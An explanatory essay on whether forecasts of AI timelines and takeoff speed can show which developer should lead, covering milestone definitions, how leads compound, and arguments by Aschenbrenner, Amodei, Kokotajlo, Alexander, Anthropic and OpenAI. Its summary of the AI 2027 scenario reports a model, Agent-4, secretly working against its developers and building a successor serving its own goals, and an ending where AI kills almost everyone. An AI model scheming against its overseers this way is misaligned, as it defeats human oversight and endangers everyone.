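# Can AI timelines and takeoff speed be predicted well enough to judge who should lead?

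## What is being forecast, and what it means to lead

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Both matter to an argument about which organisation should build the most advanced AI first. According to this argument, such AI will come soon and then improve very quickly, and the world will be safer if a careful developer is ahead when that happens. Someone who accepts this has a reason to work for that developer, fund it or write rules in its favour.

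The forecasts behind the argument are harder to compare than they look, because forecasters attach the same words to different events.

### Which event, and under what conditions

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may be forecasting: the arrival of an AI system with particular abilities, some impact on the physical world, the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), the takeover of AI research by AI, visible rule by AI, and the death of everyone. Even careful record-keepers mix them. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's history of his AGI forecasts, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, includes a 2020 statement that was about the point of no return.

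AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the most common label, and roughly means AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote that wording in *The Myth of AGI* and complain that definitions vary to suit the people who offer them. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on a test. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI came with the early language models, while Joscha Bach, a veteran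 of the field, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation.

The idea of AGI is still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from the valley and plan for being inside it, but they can't say at which step they entered it. The concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord thinks we are already in the cloud's outer mist. He prefers to forecast transformative AI, which generally means AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. His own threshold is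 AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word AGI and instead uses an ordered series of narrower milestones. The plain-language definitions of the two lower milestones below are based on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The tests come from the 2025 model.

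| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the lab's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A lab would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, the AI has the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher; it must also qualify as an AC |
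| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks | The AI's margin over the best humans is twice their margin over the median professional |

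"Research taste" here means skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It separates the SAR from the AC, which only has to write the code. A SAR could still be poor at law or medicine, and AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. The definition of a SAR has also changed. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a SAR had to do the best researcher's job faster and cheaply enough for a lab to run many copies, which the group put at 30 times the speed and 30 times the number. The later definition drops the requirements for speed and number, so SAR forecasts from April 2025 and November 2026 are not directly comparable.

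Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that some of its forecasters had assumed this before then, but the group had never settled the point. So when two people both say "AGI by 2030", one may mean an AC in a world without new regulation and the other a TED-AI in the world as they expect it to go. They may also differ on whether 2030 is their most likely year or the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not.

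### How to read a forecast

A timeline is best given as a probability distribution over years. Here is a hypothetical example, dated December 2026, for the arrival of TED-AI.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 14% | 38% |
| 2030 | 11% | 49% |
| 2031 | 8% | 57% |
| 2032–2035 | 19% | 76% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 86% |
| 2041–2050 | 8% | 94% |
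| Later or never | 6% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, which here is 2028, at 16%. The 19% for 2032–2035 is spread over four years, averaging less than 5% a year. The probability that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2028 is only 24%, so a forecaster with this distribution who names 2028 as the most likely year also thinks there is a 76% chance that it won't arrive by then.

The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, in this forecast early 2031. The 80% interval runs from early 2028 to the end of 2045, with a 10% chance that arrival comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later.

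The interval is skewed to the right, beginning about three years before the median and ending about fifteen years after it. This is because the event cannot come earlier than today, while unforeseen obstacles could delay it by decades. In an essay for Forethought, Ord finds the same shape in the forecasts of people who disagree sharply about the median. One of Kokotajlo's forecasts from earlier in 2026 peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

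Mixing up these numbers has caused confusion. After the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of 2025, it complained that several newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median from the new one and reported the difference as a delay. With the invented forecast above, the same mistake would produce a three-year "delay" even though the forecaster hadn't changed any numbers. Another mistake is to treat the date a model gives when every input is set to its median as the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. The two can differ noticeably.

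### What takeoff speed measures

Measuring takeoff speed requires a start point and an end point, and researchers choose different ones. The AI Futures Project usually measures the time from AC to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in work for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* attributes a definition based on economic growth to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Under that definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

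The same takeoff can be fast by Davidson's measure and slow by Christiano's. For example, AI might be able to do every office job years before firms, courts and building sites change enough to double world output in twelve months.

"Slow" has also become shorthand for "smooth", meaning without sudden jumps. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, because AI at each stage helps to build the next. In judging who should lead, smoothness matters less than how much AI improves during the months that separate the leading developer from the next.

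### What a lead is

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, in months of progress. It can be measured by counting the months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. One way to compare models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that the index was rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026. At that pace, a gap of five points is a lead of four months.

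The same update cites a gap of about four months between the best American and Chinese models on this index, but gives a reason to doubt it. If the gap were that small, a Chinese equal of Anthropic's Mythos Preview should already have existed, and the forecasters thought none did. Rankings of released models can also miss a company's best model. The AGI Society noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 came from an internal model more capable than the newly released Astra.

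When the pace of progress changes, a lead can also stay the same in months but change in points, or the reverse. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, a four-month lead grows from five points to ten, while a five-point lead shrinks from four months to two. The lead in months is the time a cautious developer could use for safety work before a rival catches up, and the lead in points determines what the developer can do that the rival cannot.

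The source of a lead also matters. A developer that gains six months by speeding up makes powerful AI arrive sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. If its rivals fall six months behind instead, the developer has six months to use and powerful AI arrives no sooner.

All of these measurements describe the *current* lead. The argument about who should lead concerns the *ultimate* lead, which is the lead during the critical period, when AI begins to do most AI research and choices become hard to reverse. Nobody can observe the ultimate lead yet, and the current lead is weaker evidence about it the further off the critical period is.

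### Four claims the case needs

To get from forecasts to the conclusion that people should care which of today's developers leads, four things have to be true:

- (a) The critical period is near enough to involve today's developers.
- (b) Progress in that period is fast enough for a lead to count.
- (c) The lead lasts until then.
- (d) Developers differ in ways that change the outcome.

Claim (a) depends only on timelines. In the invented forecast, TED-AI has a 24% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, when the leading firms would probably be familiar ones, and a 43% chance of arriving after 2031, when they might not be.

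Claim (b) depends on takeoff speed. If AI research runs at ten times its ordinary pace, a developer six months ahead of its rival is ahead by what would otherwise be five years of work. At the ordinary pace, the same lead amounts to about one generation of models.

Timelines also matter for (c), since each extra year gives rivals another chance to overtake the leader. Takeoff speed matters too, because an early start at automating research could widen the gap. But (c) also depends on money, chips, copying and theft, which no forecast of AGI settles. Claim (d) is about how particular organisations behave, above all under pressure. It depends on neither forecast, so people could make progress on it without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

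The case in this form needs all four claims to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80% probability and treats them as independent should give all four together 41%. That may still be enough to act on if the stakes are very high. But the claims are probably not independent. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, short timelines tend to go with fast takeoff, so (a) and (b) would tend to be true or false together. Kokotajlo is unsure the link is real, because if the milestones come late, enormous amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

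In December 2026 the leading AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and several Chinese companies behind them. In July employees of all four Western companies asked the US government to help plan a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

People hold four main views on whether it matters who leads. The boldest is that takeoff will be so fast that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to dominate all other actors. A more modest view is that the leader matters even if no one can predict when AGI will arrive, because a front-runner's conduct has effects whenever the critical period comes. A third view, which draws on arguments like those in Ord's essay for Forethought, is that the range of possible dates is too wide for anyone to pick a leader now. Lifland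 and colleagues are among those who hold the fourth view, that no developer should lead at the present pace, and who want a pause or "pacing", a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI advances.

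## The view that a fast takeoff makes the leader decisive

Supporters of this view, the boldest of the four, expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, while today's leading companies and countries are still ahead. The view does not depend on an exact date.

The evidence that this is near comes mostly from trends. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project noted that the length of coding tasks AI could handle had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. The group reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, AI might succeed at software tasks that take a skilled person years by March 2027. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research.

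The evidence that takeoff will be fast is weaker. The Institute for Progress finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says the acceleration that would follow is less well understood. This is a problem for this view, because a large error in the predicted speed would undermine it more than an error of a few years in the date.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

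Suppose two developers are on the same path, three months apart. The leader automates its research and from then on works ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has done what would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Measured in work at that pace, its lead has grown from three months to 30.

The gap is simply the lead multiplied by the speed-up. If automation only doubles the pace, the same three months turn into six.

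These figures are somewhat too high, because AI also improves when developers get more chips, and automated researchers don't make chips arrive sooner. In *AI 2027*, about half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. Making algorithmic progress ten times as fast therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. The table applies the same correction to the three-month lead.

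| Speed-up of research | Gap if all progress speeds up | Gap if half of progress stays at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 16.5 months |
| 25 times | 75 months | 39 months |

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and attributes the lead to roughly ten times as much computing power. With a tenfold speed-up, seven months would be equivalent to almost six years of progress at the old pace, or a little over three years after the correction.

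But the leader is still only three months ahead, because once the follower has automated its own research, it also makes 30 months of progress in three months. To win permanently, the leader has to use those three months to do something the follower can't undo. The arithmetic measures how much better the leader's AI would be, but not whether that would be enough to do this.

### Power and time

A developer can use its lead to dominate its rivals, or it can slow down to make its AI safe. Each month it spends on safety shortens its lead, so a plan to do both requires a long lead.

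Leopold Aschenbrenner wants both, for the United States and its allies. He made the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), soon after founding an investment firm focused on AGI. His model for the first use is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

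On the second use, he says that with a two-month lead America would race through the most dangerous period with no margin for safety, while with a two-year lead it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by stopping for six months in the middle of takeoff. He dismisses a treaty made during a close race as fanciful, because either side could break out of it too easily. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

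The Gulf War comparison holds for the longer leads, since two years at ten times the old pace is 20 years of progress. Three months at that pace is only two and a half years of progress, and it would take a 100-fold speed-up to make it 25. Aschenbrenner says a few months might be decisive for a different reason. They could separate roughly human-level AI from AI well beyond it. Better AI also doesn't produce better weapons until someone designs, builds and deploys them, and factories may not speed up as much as software. Hacking, one of the first uses he suggests, avoids this problem.

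Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more guarded case in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched American models at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* he predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only America and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Amodei was unsure how long that would last, but thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help make smarter AI. He wanted export controls to keep China from military dominance, and said everyone should share the medical and scientific benefits.

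In May 2026, Anthropic was still arguing for an American lead. Its paper *2028* (2026) urges the US government to close the gaps in its chip controls and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It says that this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which at a tenfold speed-up would be 10 to 20 years of progress at the old pace. It also warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its conclusion is convenient, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. *2028* also objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

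Two months later Amodei signed the AI workers' letter calling for a slowdown plan. This was a change of emphasis from his 2025 essay, which had proposed nothing of the kind, but he may still care about the lead. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and the companies want rules that bind all of them at once.

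### What the lead buys in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. By June 2027 OpenBrain's AI is doing most of its research, and the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every month. Chinese spies have stolen one of its models, which keeps the Chinese developer DeepCent close. In August DeepCent is two months behind. Its AI makes research 10 times faster, as OpenBrain's did in June, while OpenBrain's now makes it 25 times faster.

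In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it and return to an older model. The company's leaders hesitate because a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide, and the story splits at this point.

In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the government deploys it widely to stay ahead of China. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone, so the leader gains nothing from having kept its lead.

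In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, and trains a more transparent model that speeds it up only 20-fold. By December, DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain regains the lead because the president makes its five main American rivals sell it most of their chips. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's.

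So a two-month lead leaves time for one attempt at making the AI safe, and in the story the attempt happens to succeed. Lifland says on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the fictional company could not be confident in the result, because it had only a few months. He and his co-authors had tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown, but found it very hard to make the geopolitics realistic. Although a scenario can't show what would really happen, this one does show that even people who expect a very fast takeoff had trouble imagining how a lead of this size could be enough.

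They never offered either ending as a plan. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both expect a fast takeoff soon, but Kokotajlo wants to slow the race down, while Aschenbrenner wanted America to win it.

### Can a bigger lead mean less racing?

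People who dislike racing may have a reason to want a larger American lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the further ahead America is, the less it needs to race. Speeding up now could therefore let it slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is particularly valuable. The essay considers merging all Western AGI projects into one, which would pool their chips and might lengthen the lead.

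Forethought also explains how merging America's AI projects could backfire. China might merge its own projects in response, leaving America's lead no larger than before. And if America had merged its projects to beat China, its politicians might find it harder to stop at the crucial moment. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

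A long lead may make the leader calmer, but it can also frighten the country behind. In *AI 2027*, China considers going to war because it fears America's lead will become insurmountable. The AI Futures Project says in its summary of the scenario that the race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". Aschenbrenner also expects strong temptations to strike first.

A lead gained by going faster has a further drawback. A developer that gains six months this way and then pauses for six months reaches superintelligence no later than it would have anyway. The pause helps only if six months of safety work on very capable models is worth more than six months on weaker ones. That is plausible, since weaker models may not show the problems that matter, but the benefit depends on the developer actually pausing.

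### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, had earlier argued against the idea of a race in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that nobody won the electricity race in a way that mattered much to the balance of power. Edison got rich, and today every developed country has electricity. He says the same pattern held for cars and computers.

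A country either had nuclear weapons or didn't, so a short period of sole possession was enough for America to win the Second World War. Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, because someone two years behind has slightly worse AI, just as a country behind on bombers has slightly worse planes.

He allows one case in which there is a finish line. If AI improves itself explosively after passing some threshold, a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. But he argues that the leader would be in deep trouble too, because it would have no chance to fix the faults in one version before a vastly more powerful one replaced it, so whether AI does what people want would matter far more than whose AI it is. He accuses many advocates of racing of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises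 safety and as a contest for world power when someone suggests delay.

This is a good answer to people who want to win and don't worry about safety, and the first ending of *AI 2027* illustrates it. It works less well against Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead partly so he can use it for safety work. It also leaves out takeoffs that are faster than the spread of electricity but slower than an overnight explosion. In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes nine months. That leaves time to test one model before building the next, but a rival two months behind would still have a far weaker one. Alexander himself says he would want the careful developers to win if someone worked out how to make AI safe and the others wouldn't cooperate. In the essay, written before GPT-5, he called this academic because nobody knew how to make AI safe.

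He had doubted a fast takeoff because computing power is so often the limit. His co-authorship of *AI 2027* is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, because his job was to rewrite the other authors' material in an engaging style.

Alexander also doubts that it would matter much who was in charge after a successful takeoff. He argues that there would be so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could let people live as they liked, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no reason to put people in camps. Aschenbrenner also assumes that the ruler could not be overthrown, but he concludes that it does matter who is in charge, because a dictator could then rule forever. They disagree about how people behave when they have nothing to fear, which a forecast of takeoff cannot settle.

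### Could a gradual takeoff have a winner?

Kokotajlo (2019) once argued, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that even a gradual takeoff could give one project such an advantage. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Steam-powered iron ships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that size.

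No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried them abroad. Kokotajlo thought that a single AI project could keep secrets better than an entire economy, and would need to keep them for only a few years. He gave at least a 30% chance that, in a gradual takeoff, one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

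One of his calculations overstates the lead. He imagined a project whose lead shrinks to six months during takeoff, and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If events move 10 to 100 times faster than they did then, six months equals 5 to 50 years. It reaches the 30 years he needs only if they move at least 60 times faster.

He found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from around the start of 2021, he wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance grows only a little, and the time between them shrinks sharply.

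The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use. Suppose a developer has secret ideas worth a year of work at the old pace, and public discoveries then make everyone ten times as fast. Its rivals can now do that year of work in about five weeks.

In the earlier arithmetic, a three-month lead grows to 30 months only if the leader speeds up first and its rivals can't speed up until they have automated researchers of their own. A company that sells access to its automated researcher speeds up its rivals as well. The large gaps in *AI 2027* depend on OpenBrain keeping its best models to itself.

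Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of about four months to three years would probably be enough for world domination during a gradual takeoff, if a project could hold on to it. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start might succeed. But he now thought that widely shared progress would work strongly against any leader. A gradual takeoff could still have a winner, but the winner would need to produce much of the progress itself and keep it secret.

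### From countries to companies

Most of these arguments are about countries. Amodei expected several American companies to have enough chips for very powerful AI, so his essay gives a reason to prefer America to China but not Anthropic to OpenAI. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could use lobbying and AI-assisted persuasion to gain control of the government.

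Leads between companies also look smaller than they did. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* has a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he and his colleagues began writing in early 2024, largely because of its head start in computing power. He now thinks a close race is more likely. If the top two American developers are three weeks apart, even a tenfold speed-up in AI progress would give the leader an advantage of only about seven months of progress at the old pace.

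Lifland suspects that one company might win anyway. Chips are worth more to whoever has the best AI to run on them, so the leader could buy them from companies that have fallen behind. The government might also choose one company and rely on its AI, and that company could probably easily beat competitors whose models were nearly as good. In that case, the winner would owe its position more to the government's choice than to the three weeks.

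## The view that the leader matters even if no one can date AGI

Some people want a careful developer in front even though they don't claim to know the date of AGI or the speed of takeoff. They think there is a fair chance that AGI will come soon and that progress will then be very fast. They want protection in case that happens, just as people insure their houses without knowing when, or whether, a fire will come.

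This view requires less from forecasts than the previous one. It doesn't require that the critical period is probably near or that progress during it will probably be fast. The claim that the lead lasts is also easier to defend, because it only has to be true if AGI comes soon, which leaves rivals little time to catch up. If AGI comes late, the effort spent backing today's leader will probably have been wasted, like insurance premiums on a house that never burns. But backing a leader is still worthless unless developers differ in ways that change the outcome.

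### Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes an early version of this case. Its forecast is modest, putting the chance that developers would build broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%.

Anthropic based this figure on the growth in computing power. It put the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about 250-fold, guessed that the best models of early 2023 had used 50 times as much as GPT-3, and expected a further 1,000-fold increase over five years. Many of its staff felt that a jump that large could bring AI to human level at most tasks, though Anthropic admitted that this was intuition. The calculation also left out better algorithms, which would have brought the date closer.

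Anthropic thought rapid progress with enormous effects was more likely than not, but added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". It asked readers to accept only that the idea was too plausible to dismiss. It gave no estimate of takeoff speed, though it thought using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift".

Anthropic was even less sure how hard it would be to make such AI safe. Existing training methods might be largely enough, in which case the company accepted that its own work would matter much less. If the problem turned out to be insoluble, its job would be to prove this and help stop development. A careful developer does the most good between these extremes, where catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific work can prevent it. Anthropic also warned that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful AI exists, so a careful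 developer could find out too late which case it faces.

The company gave several reasons for building powerful models itself. The worst problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. If large models are very dangerous, probably no one will be convinced without experiments on them. And researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need more access than a paying customer gets.

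These are reasons to be near the frontier rather than to lead, since a company three months behind could study most of the same problems. Anthropic's early conduct fits this more modest aim. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for research instead of releasing it, and offered it to the public only when other public models had come closer to it in capability.

Whether staying close to the leader is good enough depends on takeoff speed, because in a fast takeoff a three-month lag could leave the company studying models far weaker than the leader's. So the case for leading rather than keeping up still depends on there being a fair chance of a fast takeoff.

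### The premise and the conclusion

Anthropic has since called its position a "calculated bet". In a passage quoted by Hacker News user kouteiheika, the company reasoned that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

The premise is hard to deny if it means only that somebody would build powerful AI even if Anthropic closed tomorrow. But a company that can't prevent AGI may still be able to bring it forward by a year. The premise also suits a follower better than a leader, because the frontier would hardly move if a company six months behind shut down, but would drop back to the second company's level if the leader did.

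The companies also help make the premise true. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that leading labs believe they cannot safely slow down alone. Each lab takes the others' speed as given, so it can honestly believe that AI is coming regardless, even though the labs might be able to delay it by years if they all slowed down together.

Even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that a worried company should build frontier models. It could study weaker models or campaign for laws instead. To justify building frontier models, it also has to argue that it will behave differently from the developers it displaces, and that the benefit of this difference will outweigh the harm from any speed it adds to the race.

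In his latest defence of this view, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, the risk depends on how they build it. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says a model's safeguards affect whether someone can use it to make a biological weapon. Keeping control of a model, in his view, depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

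None of this depends on knowing when AGI will arrive. But the words in brackets weaken the case for caring who leads, because if the law required the same precautions of every developer, it would matter less which one was in front.

### Careful, but without a solution

A common objection to this view is that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence first. If researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, any developer can use the solution. If they don't, a careful company's superintelligence will be as dangerous as a careless one's.

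Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, rejected this either-or in an online discussion. He thought developers could take measures to improve the odds that early, roughly human-level AI would be aligned "enough", even if alignment science produced no pleasant surprises. If one lab invests heavily in even basic measures and another doesn't, it could matter which builds very capable AI first.

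This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but it relies on the measures being "basic". If a measure is easy and well known, a less careful lab can copy it, and may want to for commercial reasons. Labs are more likely to differ over measures that take months, such as retraining a model whose behaviour looks wrong. A developer in a close race may feel unable to spend that time, so Karnofsky's argument is strongest when the careful lab has time to spare.

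It can also be hard to tell which lab to prefer. Someone else in the same discussion favoured OpenAI and Anthropic over DeepMind because DeepMind relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. They feared this would teach AI to seek power. All three companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this is no longer a reason to prefer OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

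The best-known promise to help a competitor build AGI first is in OpenAI's Charter, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

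The promise fits the insurance view because it puts a careful winner ahead of an OpenAI victory. But it depends on a forecast, and the condition is hard to meet because the median date has to be less than two years away. The invented numbers for TED-AI given earlier would not trigger the promise to stop competing, even though they make 2028 the most likely year.

The trigger is even harder to apply in a close race. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three developers are equally likely to be first. Each then has about a 27% chance of winning. If "success" means building AGI first, none of them qualifies, even though this is the kind of race OpenAI was worried about. If it means building AGI at all within two years, all three might qualify, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

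At least one blogger thinks OpenAI should now keep its Charter promise to stop competing. The argument, as summarised in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now expects AGI in roughly two years, while its GPT models trail those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. This doesn't meet the Charter's condition. Altman's forecast doesn't mean that a rival will reach AGI first, and leaderboards leave out unreleased models. OpenAI would also have to agree that the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter names no outside judge. If Brockman is right that OpenAI's own Astra is already AGI, the promise no longer applies, because nobody else can reach AGI first.

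The promise still stands on paper, and the clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that monitors the company, lists the promise among the commitments that survived the reorganisation.

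The agreement gives the promise only limited protection. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must notify the attorney general before consenting to certain changes, including a change of control or of the company's mission, but changes to the Charter are not on the list. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, the directors could not refuse to stop merely because stopping would cost investors a lot of money. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would count. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) points out that the company has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The coalition also asks OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to the promise and to describe how it has prepared to keep it.

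OpenAI's recent statements suggest a different plan. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, doesn't repeat the promise. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which would mean cooperation among rivals who all stay in business. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, he and Brockman argue that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Stop-and-assist would reduce competition at the frontier, the same drawback Forethought saw in merging Western AGI projects, so OpenAI has a respectable reason to abandon the promise as well as a selfish one.

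### Altman's preferred quadrant

In 2023, Altman gave a different reason why a developer might not need to know when AGI will arrive. He wrote that AGI could come soon or much later, and that takeoff could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. The table applies his reasons to the other three.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
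|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Developers can coordinate more easily and have time to learn from each model | Coordination is easier, but there is little time for it |
| AGI later | There is time to learn, but coordination is harder | Coordination is harder, and there is little time to learn |

Altman also thought that the timeline would affect the takeoff. The longer AGI takes, the more chips the world will have when it arrives, and the more suddenly AI could improve by using them. Reaching AGI early would reduce this surplus of chips, which AI researchers call a compute overhang.

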